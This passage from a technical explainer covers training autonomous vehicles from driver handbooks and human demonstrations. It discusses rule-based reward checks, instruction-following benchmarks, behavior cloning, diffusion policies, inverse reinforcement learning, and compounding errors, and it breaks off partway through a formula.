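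Newer models have done better, though on simpler tasks. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) gave a model a four-page manual for a robot arm and written procedures for handling a few toys, then had it write its own code to handle different toys. It succeeded without help in 30 of 45 trials, including 20 of 25 with stacking cups but only 7 of 15 with blocks that had to go through matching holes. In one trial it mistook a rectangular hole for the square one and pushed a cube against it harder and harder until the arm shut itself off.

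The model was instructed to rely on the manual's measurements of the robot and its workspace, but to measure each new object again. A robot driver could similarly take the car's width from the manual, but it would have to use its sensors to determine the road's grip.

Driving plans are often short. If an oil pressure lamp lights up, the manual's advice might become "signal, pull over, switch off the engine." But the trials with toys took between 3 and 68 minutes, and a car keeps moving while the model computes a plan.

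### Turning rules into checks on a proposed maneuver

The fourth approach works even if the policy was never given the handbook. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) converts parts of the UK Highway Code into four-step checks on speed, following distance and giving way. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces control commands.

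1. A separate vision-language model labels the scene with true-or-false statements, such as "the road is wet" or "a pedestrian is waiting to cross."
2. Logic software works out from these labels which rules apply and what limits they set.
3. A simple model of the car's motion calculates where the proposed action would take the car a moment later.
4. The software scores each rule that applies as +1 if the result satisfies it and −1 if it does not.

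For following distance, the software multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest factor that applies:

SD = BSD × max(F_traffic, F_visibility, F_road, F_vehicle)

Suppose the base distance is 25 meters, a wet road has a factor of 2 and poor visibility has a factor of 1.5. Applying only the larger factor gives a required distance of 50 meters. Under a stricter reading, the two factors are multiplied and the required distance is 75 meters. A programmer has to choose a number for details that the Highway Code leaves to the driver's judgment.

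Dagda and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate demonstrations and then used the checks as part of a reward for reinforcement learning:

R = S + 0.05f − ‖a − a*‖²

S is the average score of the rules that apply, and f is the share of those rules that the action satisfies. The last term is the squared difference between the proposed action a and the demonstrator's action a*, and it keeps the policy close to the demonstrations.

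Training with the checks raised the share of checks passed from 92.9 to 97.6 percent on about 3,600 CARLA images kept out of training. Despite its high overall score, the policy trained by imitation alone never slowed down when it had to give way to a pedestrian, but after training with the checks it always did. Following distance hardly improved, perhaps because it also depends on what the car in front does.

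The "expert" in these demonstrations was a program. Dagda and colleagues describe it as reacting to red lights and to obstacles ahead, so it may rarely have slowed for people waiting to cross, which would have left the policy few examples to imitate. The test was also open loop, and the reward included nothing for finishing the trip. When going straight, the best version of the policy accelerated in only 4 percent of cases, compared with about 10 percent for the other two versions. A car that brakes too often can pass all three checks and still be a nuisance or a danger to the traffic behind it.

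In this experiment the checks were used in training, but they could also run in the car and block a bad maneuver before it starts. The robot arm in Talwar and colleagues' experiment had similar protection from software that the model could not change, which limited the arm's speed, its grip and the space it could move in. But these limits covered only the point between the fingertips. In two trials the arm rotated its gripper while that point stayed inside the permitted space, and the body of the gripper swung once toward the arm and once into the table. A check on a car similarly has to cover the whole vehicle, including the rear corner that cuts inside the path of the front wheels on a turn.

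### From a handbook sentence to a turn not taken

A robot car driving at 30 km/h has been told to turn right into a side street 40 meters ahead. The sign at the corner, a red disc with a white bar, did not appear in its training. The driver's handbook shows the same sign with the sentence "Do not enter this road."

Demonstrations are little help in teaching a robot to obey a sign that forbids turning into a side street, because recordings of drivers who obey the sign look just like those of drivers who never wanted to turn. The robot has to get from the sentence that states the rule to the right action in several steps.

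| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. See | The model finds the sign in the camera image | A parked van or low sun hides it |
| 2. Identify | The model matches it to the picture in the handbook | It confuses the sign with another red one |
| 3. Look up | The search returns the rule and its exceptions | It returns another country's rule, or omits an exception for buses |
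| 4. Locate | The model connects the sign to the side street | It connects the sign to the car's own road and stops in traffic |
| 5. Plan | "Turn right" becomes "go straight and find another route" | The model keeps the original turn |
| 6. Move | The policy holds its lane past the side street | The new plan arrives when the car is already turning |
| 7. Check | Software rejects any path into the side street | It relies on the same camera and misses the same sign |

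If each of the first six steps works 95 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, all six work together only 74 percent of the time. The seventh step can catch many of the failures, but only if it has its own source of information, such as a map of one-way streets. A cautious default also helps. A robot that doesn't recognize a sign at the entrance to a street can skip the turn, which usually adds a minute or two to the trip.

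Fine-tuning removes the third step because the rule is already in the model. This saves time at the corner but makes it harder for engineers to tell whether a mistake came from the wrong rule or the wrong sign.

### Spoken instructions

A passenger's spoken instruction also becomes text once software transcribes it, but the robot has to act on it immediately. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving models follow such instructions. A model that turns left at an intersection after being told "turn left" might have done so anyway. The researchers therefore ran each scene twice from the same starting point, once with each of two safe, feasible but conflicting instructions, such as turning left and going straight.

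The models rarely succeeded with both instructions in a pair. Across six systems in CARLA, 93.2 percent of successful runs had no matching success with the other instruction. The highest success rate was 12.2 percent on single instructions and 1 percent on pairs. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, the model Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along its route, yet it did not complete a single pair, a failure that its driving alone would not reveal.

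Rewording was also a problem. No system in CARLA completed both halves of a pair under all three phrasings. The researchers also tried a few requests that would have been unsafe to follow literally. The systems sometimes refused correctly, but they failed all 24 trials in which they should have done something safe instead. In the study by You and colleagues, an instruction counts as complete only if the car meets every condition, so some of the failures were near misses. Even so, a team should not rely on a spoken "don't turn here" as a safety measure until the model has passed this kind of paired test.

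PIBOT, the humanoid pilot from the South Korean university KAIST, has followed a stricter kind of spoken order. KAIST's *Prof. David Hyunchul Shim's Team Successfully Demonstrates Naval Vessel Steering* describes how the robot steered a simulated ship for an hour at a navy training center on July 23, 2026. An officer gave orders such as "Rudder left 5 degrees, steady on 330 degrees!" The robot repeated each order, turned the wheel by hand, watched the ship's heading and reported when it was steady. The simulation included busy narrow channels, bad weather and darkness.

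Naval orders are easier to follow than a passenger's remarks because they have a fixed form and specify the result as a number. The helmsman also repeats each order, so the officer can catch a misheard word before the ship turns. A robot car could likewise repeat a new destination before changing course, but it would have to obey "stop!" immediately.

The test took place on land, although KAIST describes it as an experiment in a real naval environment. The announcement gives no error rates or response times, which the team still planned to analyze. Later tests are planned on a vessel, then at sea by day, and finally on long voyages by day and night.

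PIBOT was originally designed to fly aircraft. *Toward Fully Autonomous Aviation* (Min, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a pilot that works in cockpits built for humans and uses a language model for specialist knowledge. According to the 2023 Euronews report *Meet 'Pibot,' the humanoid robot that can safely pilot an airplane*, its makers expected it to memorize aircraft manuals, emergency procedures and the world's navigation charts, fly without errors, and be complete by 2026.

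The evidence so far is more modest. KAIST's *Humanoid Robot Pilot PIBOT Wins Best Paper Award*, from June 2026, shows PIBOT flying a simulator and working the instruments and control stick while seated in a KLA-100, a small Korean aircraft. The article does not report a flight in the aircraft, and a second version of the robot was still in development. Storing a manual is easy for a computer, but nobody has yet published figures showing how often PIBOT finds the right emergency procedure and carries it out correctly.

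### Why passing a written test does not show driving skill

A written test is a reasonable filter for people because they also have to pass a road test, and because someone who can read the questions can already see, move and judge distances. A language model may have none of these abilities. The written test also leaves out part of a driver's task, since the questions describe the scene, point out the detail that matters and list four possible answers, with time to choose between them.

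*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested general-purpose models on driving a real Toyota Corolla along a 127-meter lane between cones in a parking lot. The models received camera images and sent steering and speed commands, and the car kept moving while they worked out the next command. Each model had up to three attempts, and a person was ready to brake.

| Model | Best distance, as a share of the course |
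|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, after 4 minutes and 44 seconds. The researchers estimate that a sixteen-year-old would need well under a minute. The result is still remarkable for a model that probably had no special training in driving. The course had no traffic or signs, so none of the failures came from not knowing the law.

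The models often identified what they had done wrong, but two of the four still failed to correct it, which Ramabadran and colleagues call a gap between knowing and doing. GPT-5.6 Sol had assumed that a cone's color showed which side of the lane it marked. After its second attempt, it identified this mistake and planned to ignore the colors, but its third attempt ended in the same place. Grok 4.6 planned to send each command before the last one ran out, but sent every one too late. The researchers ran only one series of attempts per model, so more trials could change the ranking.

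Delay made things worse, because GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.9 seconds after each step to issue the next driving command. At 30 km/h, a car covers 41 meters in that time, which is the distance to the side street in the no-entry example. A large model is therefore better suited to reading the handbook and planning ahead, while a faster policy steers and brakes.

### When the handbook and the demonstrations disagree

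Demonstrators break rules, and a policy that imitates them well will break the same ones. After imitation training, the policy in Dagda and colleagues' experiment kept to a safe speed on every wet road but on only 43.6 percent of icy ones. The researchers attributed the low figure to demonstrations that were too fast. Training with the checks raised the icy-road figure to 100 percent. But the researchers mention only clear and rainy weather in the recordings, so some of the "icy" roads may have been wet ones that the vision model mislabeled. Anyone judging whether a driver broke a rule should first confirm that the rule applied.

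If the rule did apply, the next step is to find out why the driver ignored it. Crossing a solid line to get around a fallen tree is probably the right thing to do, and the recording is valuable as an example of an exception, but crossing it to save time is wrong. An automatic check would flag both cases, so a person has to tell them apart.

When a text and a demonstration conflict, which one to follow depends on the kind of text. Where the law requires or forbids something, the robot should follow the handbook. The team can remove the illegal action from the training data and keep the rest of the drive, including how smoothly the driver braked. Where the handbook only gives advice or leaves room for judgment, several good drivers who agree are probably the better guide. On the limits of the car itself, the vehicle manual should take priority over both the handbook and the drivers, since the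 demonstrator may have learned to drive in a different car.

A reward that combines rules and imitation does not guarantee this order. Suppose three rules apply, and the demonstrator satisfied two of them with the throttle at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Copying the demonstrator earns about 0.37. Releasing the throttle completely would satisfy all three rules and earn 1.05, but the penalty for departing from the demonstration is 0.9², or 0.81, which leaves 0.24. The car therefore gets a higher reward for breaking the rule. Engineers can reduce the weight of the imitation term, but for rules that the car must never break, they should add a check that blocks the maneuver regardless of the reward.

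Rules in the handbook also sometimes conflict, as when a driver can make room for an ambulance only by crossing a line that drivers may not cross. Leading models got fewer than half of such questions right in DriveCombo, so before the robot drives, the team should write down which rule takes priority and have someone who knows the local law check the list.

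## Training the robot to reproduce the demonstrations

Once a team has chosen its recordings and cut out the illegal maneuvers, it can start training, usually with behavior cloning. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version from the chip maker NVIDIA. The network, PilotNet, learned from images of the road paired with the steering angles of a person driving a data-collection car. Today's networks are far larger and predict more than a steering angle, but they are trained in much the same way.

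### From recordings to a trained policy

Engineers begin by putting the sensor and control records on one timeline. Cameras and steering sensors take readings at different moments, so software usually interpolates the control readings to match the time of each camera frame. If the steering sensor reads 4 degrees at 12.35 seconds and 6 degrees at 12.45, the frame from 12.40 gets 5 degrees. A constant delay in one record is harder to notice. Engineers can find it by comparing the car's measured rate of turning with how fast the view swings sideways in the video, then shifting one record until the two match.

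Next, the team divides the recordings into a training set, a validation set for comparing models, and a test set that nobody uses until the end. The team should keep each drive within one set rather than divide the examples at random, because neighboring examples are almost identical. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Each example covers 16 seconds, and a new one starts every 1.5 seconds, so two neighbors share 14.5 seconds. If one were used for training and the other for validation, a model that had merely memorized its training data would score well. Holding back entire routes also shows whether the policy can cope with new roads, and holding back entire days shows whether it can cope with different weather, roadworks and parked cars.

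The team must also choose what the policy predicts. A policy that predicts wheel and pedal positions needs no further conversion, but it suits only one kind of car. A policy can instead predict a path for a separate controller to follow. NVIDIA's current driving models, called Alpamayo, predict the next 6.4 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the developers first had the model predict positions on the road, but noise in the recorded positions often interfered with training. A single point that is 5 centimeters too far forward makes the car appear to gain 0.5 m/s and then lose 1 m/s a tenth of a second later, a deceleration of 10 m/s², which is about the most an ordinary car can manage. The developers switched to predicting acceleration and curvature, smoothed the recorded values, and calculated the path from the model's predictions.

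Training then adjusts the network to reduce the prediction loss. With a route command and an action that has several parts, the squared-error loss becomes:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ (π_θ(oᵢ, cᵢ)ⱼ − aᵢⱼ) / sⱼ ]²

As in the stop-sign formula, N is the number of training pairs, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π_θ is its prediction, oᵢ is the observation and a is the driver's action. Three symbols are new:

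- cᵢ is the route command.
- j counts through the parts of the action, here curvature and acceleration.
- sⱼ is the typical size of part j, usually its standard deviation in the training data.

Leaving out sⱼ can ruin the training. Suppose the network drives straight where the road bends with a radius of 50 meters. The curvature error is 0.02 per meter, which adds only 0.0004 to the sum. An acceleration error of 0.2 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice, adds 0.04, a hundred times as much. With sⱼ set to typical sizes of 0.01 per meter for curvature and 0.8 m/s² for acceleration, the missed bend adds 4 and the acceleration error about 0.06.

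Software can't process all the data at once, so for each update it takes a small batch, calculates how the loss would change if each number in θ changed slightly, and moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Baniodeh and colleagues used batches of 512 from their 541 million examples, so one pass through the data would take just over a million updates.

Training yields many candidate policies, because teams save the network at intervals and try several sizes. The validation loss is a reasonable first filter, although a low loss doesn't guarantee good driving. When Baniodeh and colleagues let models of different sizes drive in simulation, those trained with more computing power had a lower loss and fewer failed drives. Earlier studies had found little connection between prediction error and closed-loop driving performance, but they compared models that differed in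 design and loss function as well as size. A team can therefore use the loss to choose among versions of one design, but should rely on closed-loop driving to choose between designs. The simulated drives also partly measured how closely the car matched the human driver, because a drive counted as a failure if the car collided or if it got much farther or less far than the human had.

### Why a junction needs a route command

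Two drivers at the same junction may turn in different directions because they are going to different places. Their camera images are nearly identical, so a policy that receives only images cannot predict both actions correctly. *Conditional imitation* solves this by adding the route command c to the input, as in the formula above. The command comes from the driver's planned route or the turn the driver then made during training, and from the navigation system on the road.

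The command can take several forms. Waymo's researchers gave their models a rough line along the planned route, which they added after the main training in a short extra round that used at most a thousandth as much computing power. Alpamayo 1.5 accepts commands in plain words, and *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) tested it with "Turn left," "Go straight" and "Turn right."

A policy may still ignore the command, as You and colleagues showed in tests with conflicting instructions. Ordinary driving data may contribute to this, because most stretches of road offer only one way to go. The command then makes no difference to the driver's action, and a network can reach a low loss while barely using it. Engineers can counter this problem by increasing the share of junctions in the training data.

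### The average of two good paths

A route command doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide lane. Half the drivers pass it 1.5 meters to the left of center and half 1.5 meters to the right, all of them under the command "go straight." If the policy predicts an offset y, with right as positive, its expected squared error is:

½(y + 1.5)² + ½(y − 1.5)² = y² + 2.25

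The loss is lowest at y = 0, where it is 2.25 and the car drives straight at the obstacle. No driver took this path, and copying either group of drivers would be safe but gives a loss of 4.5. More data of the same kind would not change this. If 70 percent of the drivers pass on the left, the prediction with the lowest loss is 0.6 meters left of center, and a car 1.8 meters wide still hits the obstacle.

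If training minimizes the absolute error instead of its square, every offset between the two paths scores the same when the drivers split evenly. With a 70–30 split, the majority's path has the lowest average error. Predicting that path is safe here but discards the other option, which becomes a problem when a cyclist is on the left.

### Policies that can represent several good actions

The more general solution is to predict how likely each action is, then pick one. Waymo's researchers divided possible movements into a fixed set of small steps, called *motion tokens*, and trained the model to assign each one a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the movement that followed. In the obstacle example, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving left and right 50 percent each and the middle zero.

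Tokens are simple to train with, but they limit precision and can fail in ways that a single number cannot. AutoVLA, a research model, has 2,048 action tokens and describes each path with ten of them. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) found that it sometimes produced a different number of tokens, which left the car without a valid path. This affected at most 0.15 percent of the samples in any one test. But at ten decisions a second, that rate would mean about one failure every 67 seconds, so a car would need a fallback.

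A *diffusion policy* produces continuous actions. In training, software adds random noise to the driver's action, and the network learns to estimate the noise:

a_t = √ᾱ_t · a₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

loss = ‖ε_θ(o, a_t, t) − ε‖²

Here a₀ is the driver's action, ε is the noise, and a_t is the mixture at step t. The number ᾱ_t starts near 1 and falls as t rises, so later steps contain more noise. The network's estimate of the noise, ε_θ, is based on the observation, the noisy action and the step number. To drive, the policy starts with pure noise and removes some of it at each step until only an action is left.

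This loss is also a squared error, but it doesn't lead the car into the obstacle, because the network receives the noisy action as well as the observation. Suppose ᾱ_t is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of one meter, and the noisy offset is 0.8 meters to the right. That offset is about 30 times as likely to have come from a driver who passed on the right as from one who passed on the left. The best estimate of the original action is therefore about 1.4 meters to the right, and the remaining steps bring it closer to 1.5. A different random start could lead to the left.

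Alpamayo uses *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the network receives a point on the straight line between random noise ε and the driver's action a during training, and learns the direction from the noise to the action, a − ε.

A policy that can produce several paths must still choose one. If it chose again ten times a second, the car might start left, switch to the right and hit the obstacle. Committing to several actions at a time, known as action chunking, reduces this risk. In their closed-loop tests, Baniodeh and colleagues sampled 128 paths and chose the one with the smallest average distance to the others, with an adjustable bonus for progress. This rule can fail when the drivers split evenly between left and right. A path on the left is close to half of the samples and 3 meters from the other half, so its average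 distance is slightly more than 1.5 meters. A single stray path through the middle is 1.5 meters from both groups, so the rule could choose it. The released version of Alpamayo 1.5 gives no score for ranking its paths, so *Beyond Waypoint Regression* evaluated only the first one.

### What the Diffusion-2BC experiments found

Diffusion policies can represent several choices, but they don't necessarily drive well. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, tried to make them more reliable by combining the two losses. Their network processes the image once, then splits into a branch that estimates the noise and another that predicts the action directly with a squared-error loss:

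L = α · L_squared error + (1 − α) · L_diffusion

The weight α is either fixed at 0.3 or reduced during training. The direct branch helps the network learn which parts of the image matter, and the researchers remove it after training. This leaves an ordinary diffusion policy, which can still choose between left and right.

| Test | Squared error | Diffusion | Diffusion-2BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy task: average distance from a correct answer | 4.02 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
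| CARLA, route shown: share of the time limit completed | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| CARLA, no route, training town: best average distance | 125 | 52 | 305 |
| CARLA, no route, new town: best average distance | 71 | 166 | 384 |

In the toy task, the policy had to pick a point on any of several shapes in an image, so the correct points often lay in several separate areas. Training with squared error worked badly, as the obstacle example suggests. When the route was visible in CARLA, both diffusion methods learned to finish every drive without a violation, Diffusion-2BC after 150 passes through the data and plain diffusion after 300.

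The tests without a route are the most interesting. In the town used for training, plain diffusion got less than half as far as squared error, because its driving varied so much from run to run. The squared-error policy repeated the same drive every time. Diffusion-2BC went much farther than either, both there and in a town that was not in the training data. (The distances are in the simulator's own units.)

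These results are good evidence that a direct training signal can help a diffusion policy, but weak evidence about real driving. In CARLA, a program provided the demonstrations, and the policies received a simplified map-like view of the road. In the tests without a route, the researchers turned off the checks for red lights and stop signs, and all the drives in a set began at the same place. Each figure in the last two rows is also the best of several saved versions, which inflates the results for every method. For all three methods, the version that went farthest in the training town was not the one that went farthest in the new town, so tests on familiar roads may not identify the best version for unfamiliar ones.

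An earlier experiment by Machado and Antonelo used human demonstrations from 20 laps of a simple racing game. A policy trained with plain diffusion reached an expert-level score on 41 percent of new tracks, while one trained with squared error never did.

Diffusion also takes longer, because each action requires several passes through the network. On an ordinary gaming graphics card, 100 decisions took 32 seconds with either diffusion method and 5 seconds with squared error. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 4.4 meters per decision with diffusion and 0.7 meters with squared error. Better hardware and faster methods can close much of this gap. *Alpamayo-R1* reports taking 99 milliseconds from input to path in road tests, during which a car at the same speed would travel about 1.4 meters.

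### Inferring the goal behind the behavior

Behavior cloning copies drivers' actions, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain them. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, an expert shows a robot how to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a certain intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and the robot can apply those preferences to streets that are not in the demonstrations.

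The usual approach is to describe the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Each φ is a feature, such as time spent or stops made, and each w is a weight that the algorithm has to find. This is difficult because many sets of weights fit the same behavior. Suppose a driver chooses a 10-minute route with two stop signs over a 14-minute route with five. The driver may care only about time or only about stops. Both explanations fit, but they lead to different choices between a 9-minute route with six stops and a 12-minute route with one. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the driver's best choice, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior. Further demonstrations help only if they include choices for which the explanations predict different behavior.

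One method, *apprenticeship learning*, works around the problem without finding the true reward.

1. Calculate the expert's average total for each feature, such as minutes and stops per trip.
2. Find the weights that make the expert look better than every policy tried so far, by the widest possible margin.
3. Train a new policy to maximize the reward with those weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is close to zero.

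At that point the robot's feature totals nearly match the expert's. If the distance between them is at most ε and the weight vector has length at most 1, the robot's total reward is within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee covers only the listed features. If the list omits passenger comfort, the robot can match the expert on time and stops while braking much harder.

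Gammelli and colleagues describe two other ways to choose among rewards. *Maximum margin planning* allows for some cases in which the expert does worse than another policy, so it is better suited to learning from imperfect drivers. *Maximum entropy* methods choose a reward while assuming as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show. All of these methods usually have to retrain a policy repeatedly as the reward changes, so they need a good simulator or a safe place to practice. Behavior cloning needs neither, so it is easier to start with.

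### How driving developers used imitation in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA publishes the most detail. Its *LLM Info*, a fact sheet from August 2026, lists 80,000 hours of driving video for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, and about 115,000 hours for the larger Alpamayo 2 Super. These recordings are private. NVIDIA's public driving dataset contains 1,700 hours from 25 countries. Alpamayo learns to predict the path and to write a short reason for each maneuver, and its developers then improve it with reinforcement learning. The fact sheet describes the models as teachers that run in data centers. Carmakers can use them to train smaller models for their vehicles, so the model in the car may be imitating another model rather than a person.

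Waymo has moved in the same direction. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, excluding any miles the car had driven itself. Their study was research and did not describe the software in Waymo's taxis. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo explains that it used to rely heavily on human driving but now has far more data from its driverless cars. Software flags poor driving in those records, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train on. It also uses large teacher models to train the smaller ones in the cars.

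Waymo and Tesla disagree about how much to leave to a single network. Tesla trains one network to go from sensor data to controls, an approach known as *end-to-end* learning, Teslarati reported. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, described the company's approach in a post on October 25, 2025, according to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a purely end-to-end system's decisions are too hard to understand. Waymo also trains its model as a whole, but a separate system in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. That check could catch a path down the middle, whatever loss was used to train the model.

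Elluswamy also wrote that robots trained on recordings of people "learn values that are aligned with what humans value," as quoted in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The example of the two routes gives reason to doubt this, because the same behavior can come from different values. A network can copy how drivers steer around a puddle without learning whether they wanted to protect the car or avoid splashing a pedestrian.

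Wayve, a British developer, sells end-to-end driving software to carmakers, including Nissan. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company wants one large model it can adapt quickly to each customer's needs. Fewer figures on training data are public for Wayve and Tesla than for Waymo and NVIDIA.

More demonstrations generally help, but with diminishing returns. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study by Naumann and colleagues in which each doubling of the data brought roughly the same improvement, so each further gain requires twice as much driving data. Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best way to use ten times the computing power was to make the model about four times as large and train it on nearly three times as many examples. Improvement also began to level off in their study, perhaps because some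 human behavior is unpredictable or because the dataset was too small. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), behavior cloning approached a plateau after about 20,000 simulated scenes, while reinforcement learning on no more than 10,000 led to far fewer collisions.

NVIDIA's figures fit this pattern. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times the size of version 1.5 and was trained on 44 percent more hours of video, yet its average path error on difficult recordings fell only from 0.916 to 0.911 meters. Its closed-loop score rose from 1.37 to 1.50, a difference within the margins of error. Version 1.5 had nearly doubled version 1's score of 0.73 with the same number of hours of video. NVIDIA had changed the underlying language model and added reinforcement learning for that version, so the gain can't be credited to either change alone.

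## How small mistakes grow, and how to limit them

A policy can predict a driver's steering almost perfectly and still drive off the road, because its small errors lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. This problem, called covariate shift, was already a concern when ALVINN first steered a van.

### ALVINN and the driver who stayed in the lane

ALVINN was a neural network that drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau describes training the first version, from 1989, on 1,200 simulated pictures of the road from many positions and angles, rather than on a person's driving. It then drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions while somebody drove, but warned that besides accurate driving, the network would need examples of how to return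 to the center of the road after a mistake.

A later version did learn from a driver, in about five minutes, while the van moved at 4 miles per hour. Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the driver kept to the middle of the road, so no image showed the road from half a meter to the left, and no steering command showed how to get back from there. On long straight stretches, hundreds of similar images could also make the network lose what it had learned about curves.

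Pomerleau's remedy was to create the missing examples in software.

1. The software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 meters. The van then seemed to be up to 1.75 meters off course. Pixels showing nearby ground moved farther than those showing distant ground, to keep the perspective right.
2. It adjusted the driver's steering direction for each shifted image to allow for the extra distance from the center.
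3. It added the original and the 14 shifted images to a store of 200. They replaced the ten images on which the network's error was lowest and five others chosen at random.
4. It updated the network on all 200 images, then repeated the process about 50 times.

The 1989 version was trained to steer along the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. If the van was half a meter off center on a straight road, the correction was a curve with a radius of about 49 meters.

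After this training, ALVINN drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data. Pomerleau doesn't compare it with a network trained without the shifted images, so it is unclear how much they helped. The method also covers only errors in the car's sideways position, so it doesn't train the network to correct for driving too fast or too close to the truck in front.

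### Why mistakes can grow with the square of time

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly small mistakes can grow. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and the policy has an average chance ε of choosing wrongly at each one, measured in situations the demonstrator encountered. The worst case follows in four steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the robot meets the same situations as the demonstrator, so ε is the right error rate.
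2. The chance of making at least one mistake during the drive is at most the sum of the chances at each decision, which is Tε.
3. After a mistake, the robot may be somewhere the demonstrator never went. At worst, every later decision is also wrong, which makes at most T wrong decisions.
4. The expected number of wrong decisions is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving has 600. With a 0.1 percent chance of error at each, a robot that recovers at once makes 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 wrong decisions on average. If the robot never recovers, decision t is wrong whenever a mistake has occurred by then, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding this up over the whole minute gives:

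E = T − (1 − ε) × [1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ] / ε = 600 − 999 × 0.4514 ≈ 149

The average combines two very different outcomes. About 55 percent of these one-minute drives contain no mistakes, while the others go wrong for an average of 330 decisions. A single short test is therefore more likely than not to look perfect.

The bound of T²ε gives 360 rather than 149 because it also covers the case where all the risk is in the first decision. If that decision had a 60 percent chance of being wrong and the others had none, the average error rate would still be 0.1 percent, but the expected number of wrong decisions would be 0.6 × 600 = 360.

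Longer drives widen the gap between the two robots. Over two minutes, the one that recovers makes 1.2 wrong decisions and the other makes about 502. Most real robots fall in between. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, points out that T should represent how long the effects of a mistake last, which may be much shorter than the trip. If the robot needs two seconds to recover, it makes about 12 wrong decisions a minute. Halving the error rate of the robot that never recovers only reduces its one-minute total from 149 to 82, so teaching it to recover helps far more than making it slightly more accurate.

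### Why continuous control can be worse

The calculation above treats each decision as right or wrong, but a steering angle is almost never exactly right. What matters is whether the resulting offset shrinks or grows. Suppose a car is 1 centimeter off its path, and its policy responds so badly that the offset grows by 2 percent at each step:

offset after t steps = 1 cm × 1.02ᵗ

Suppose a car starts 1 centimeter from the center of its lane and this offset grows by 2 percent at each step. At ten steps a second, the offset is 7 centimeters after 10 seconds and 52 centimeters after 20. A car 1.8 meters wide in a 3.5-meter lane has 85 centimeters to spare on each side, so it reaches the edge of the lane 2.4 seconds later. If the offset shrank by 2 percent at each step instead, only 0.2 millimeters would remain after 20 seconds.

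A policy also adds new errors as it drives. If each step adds 1 millimeter of error, the total never exceeds 5 centimeters in the shrinking case, but reaches 2.6 meters after 200 steps in the growing one.

Engineers call a system *stable* if the effects of a disturbance die away. Two kinds of stability matter here. In an *open-loop stable* system, they die away even if the actions are fixed in advance. In a *closed-loop stable* system, they die away when a particular driver or policy responds to what happens. The theoretical work described below uses a strict definition, which compares two runs of the same system:

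‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ C ρᵗ⁻¹ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

Here x is the state of the system, such as the car's position and heading, and u is the action. The primes mark the second run, C is a constant of at least 1, ρ is between 0 and 1, and the sum covers all steps k before t. The first term is the difference in starting points, which shrinks by the factor ρ at every step. The second term adds up the differences in the actions, each of which also shrinks over time.

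A car's position in its lane is not open-loop stable, so the driver has to keep correcting it by steering. With the steering wheel held still at 50 km/h, a heading error of one degree carries the car 24 centimeters sideways every second. The car's speed, however, is open-loop stable. If two cars start at slightly different speeds with their accelerators in the same position, drag brings them toward the same speed.

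### When the penalty for long drives disappears

Two theoretical studies reached what look like opposite conclusions about long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the length of the task need not matter at all. Their version of behavior cloning uses the same logarithmic loss as Waymo's motion tokens, which is also the usual loss for language models. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability 1 − δ:

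shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

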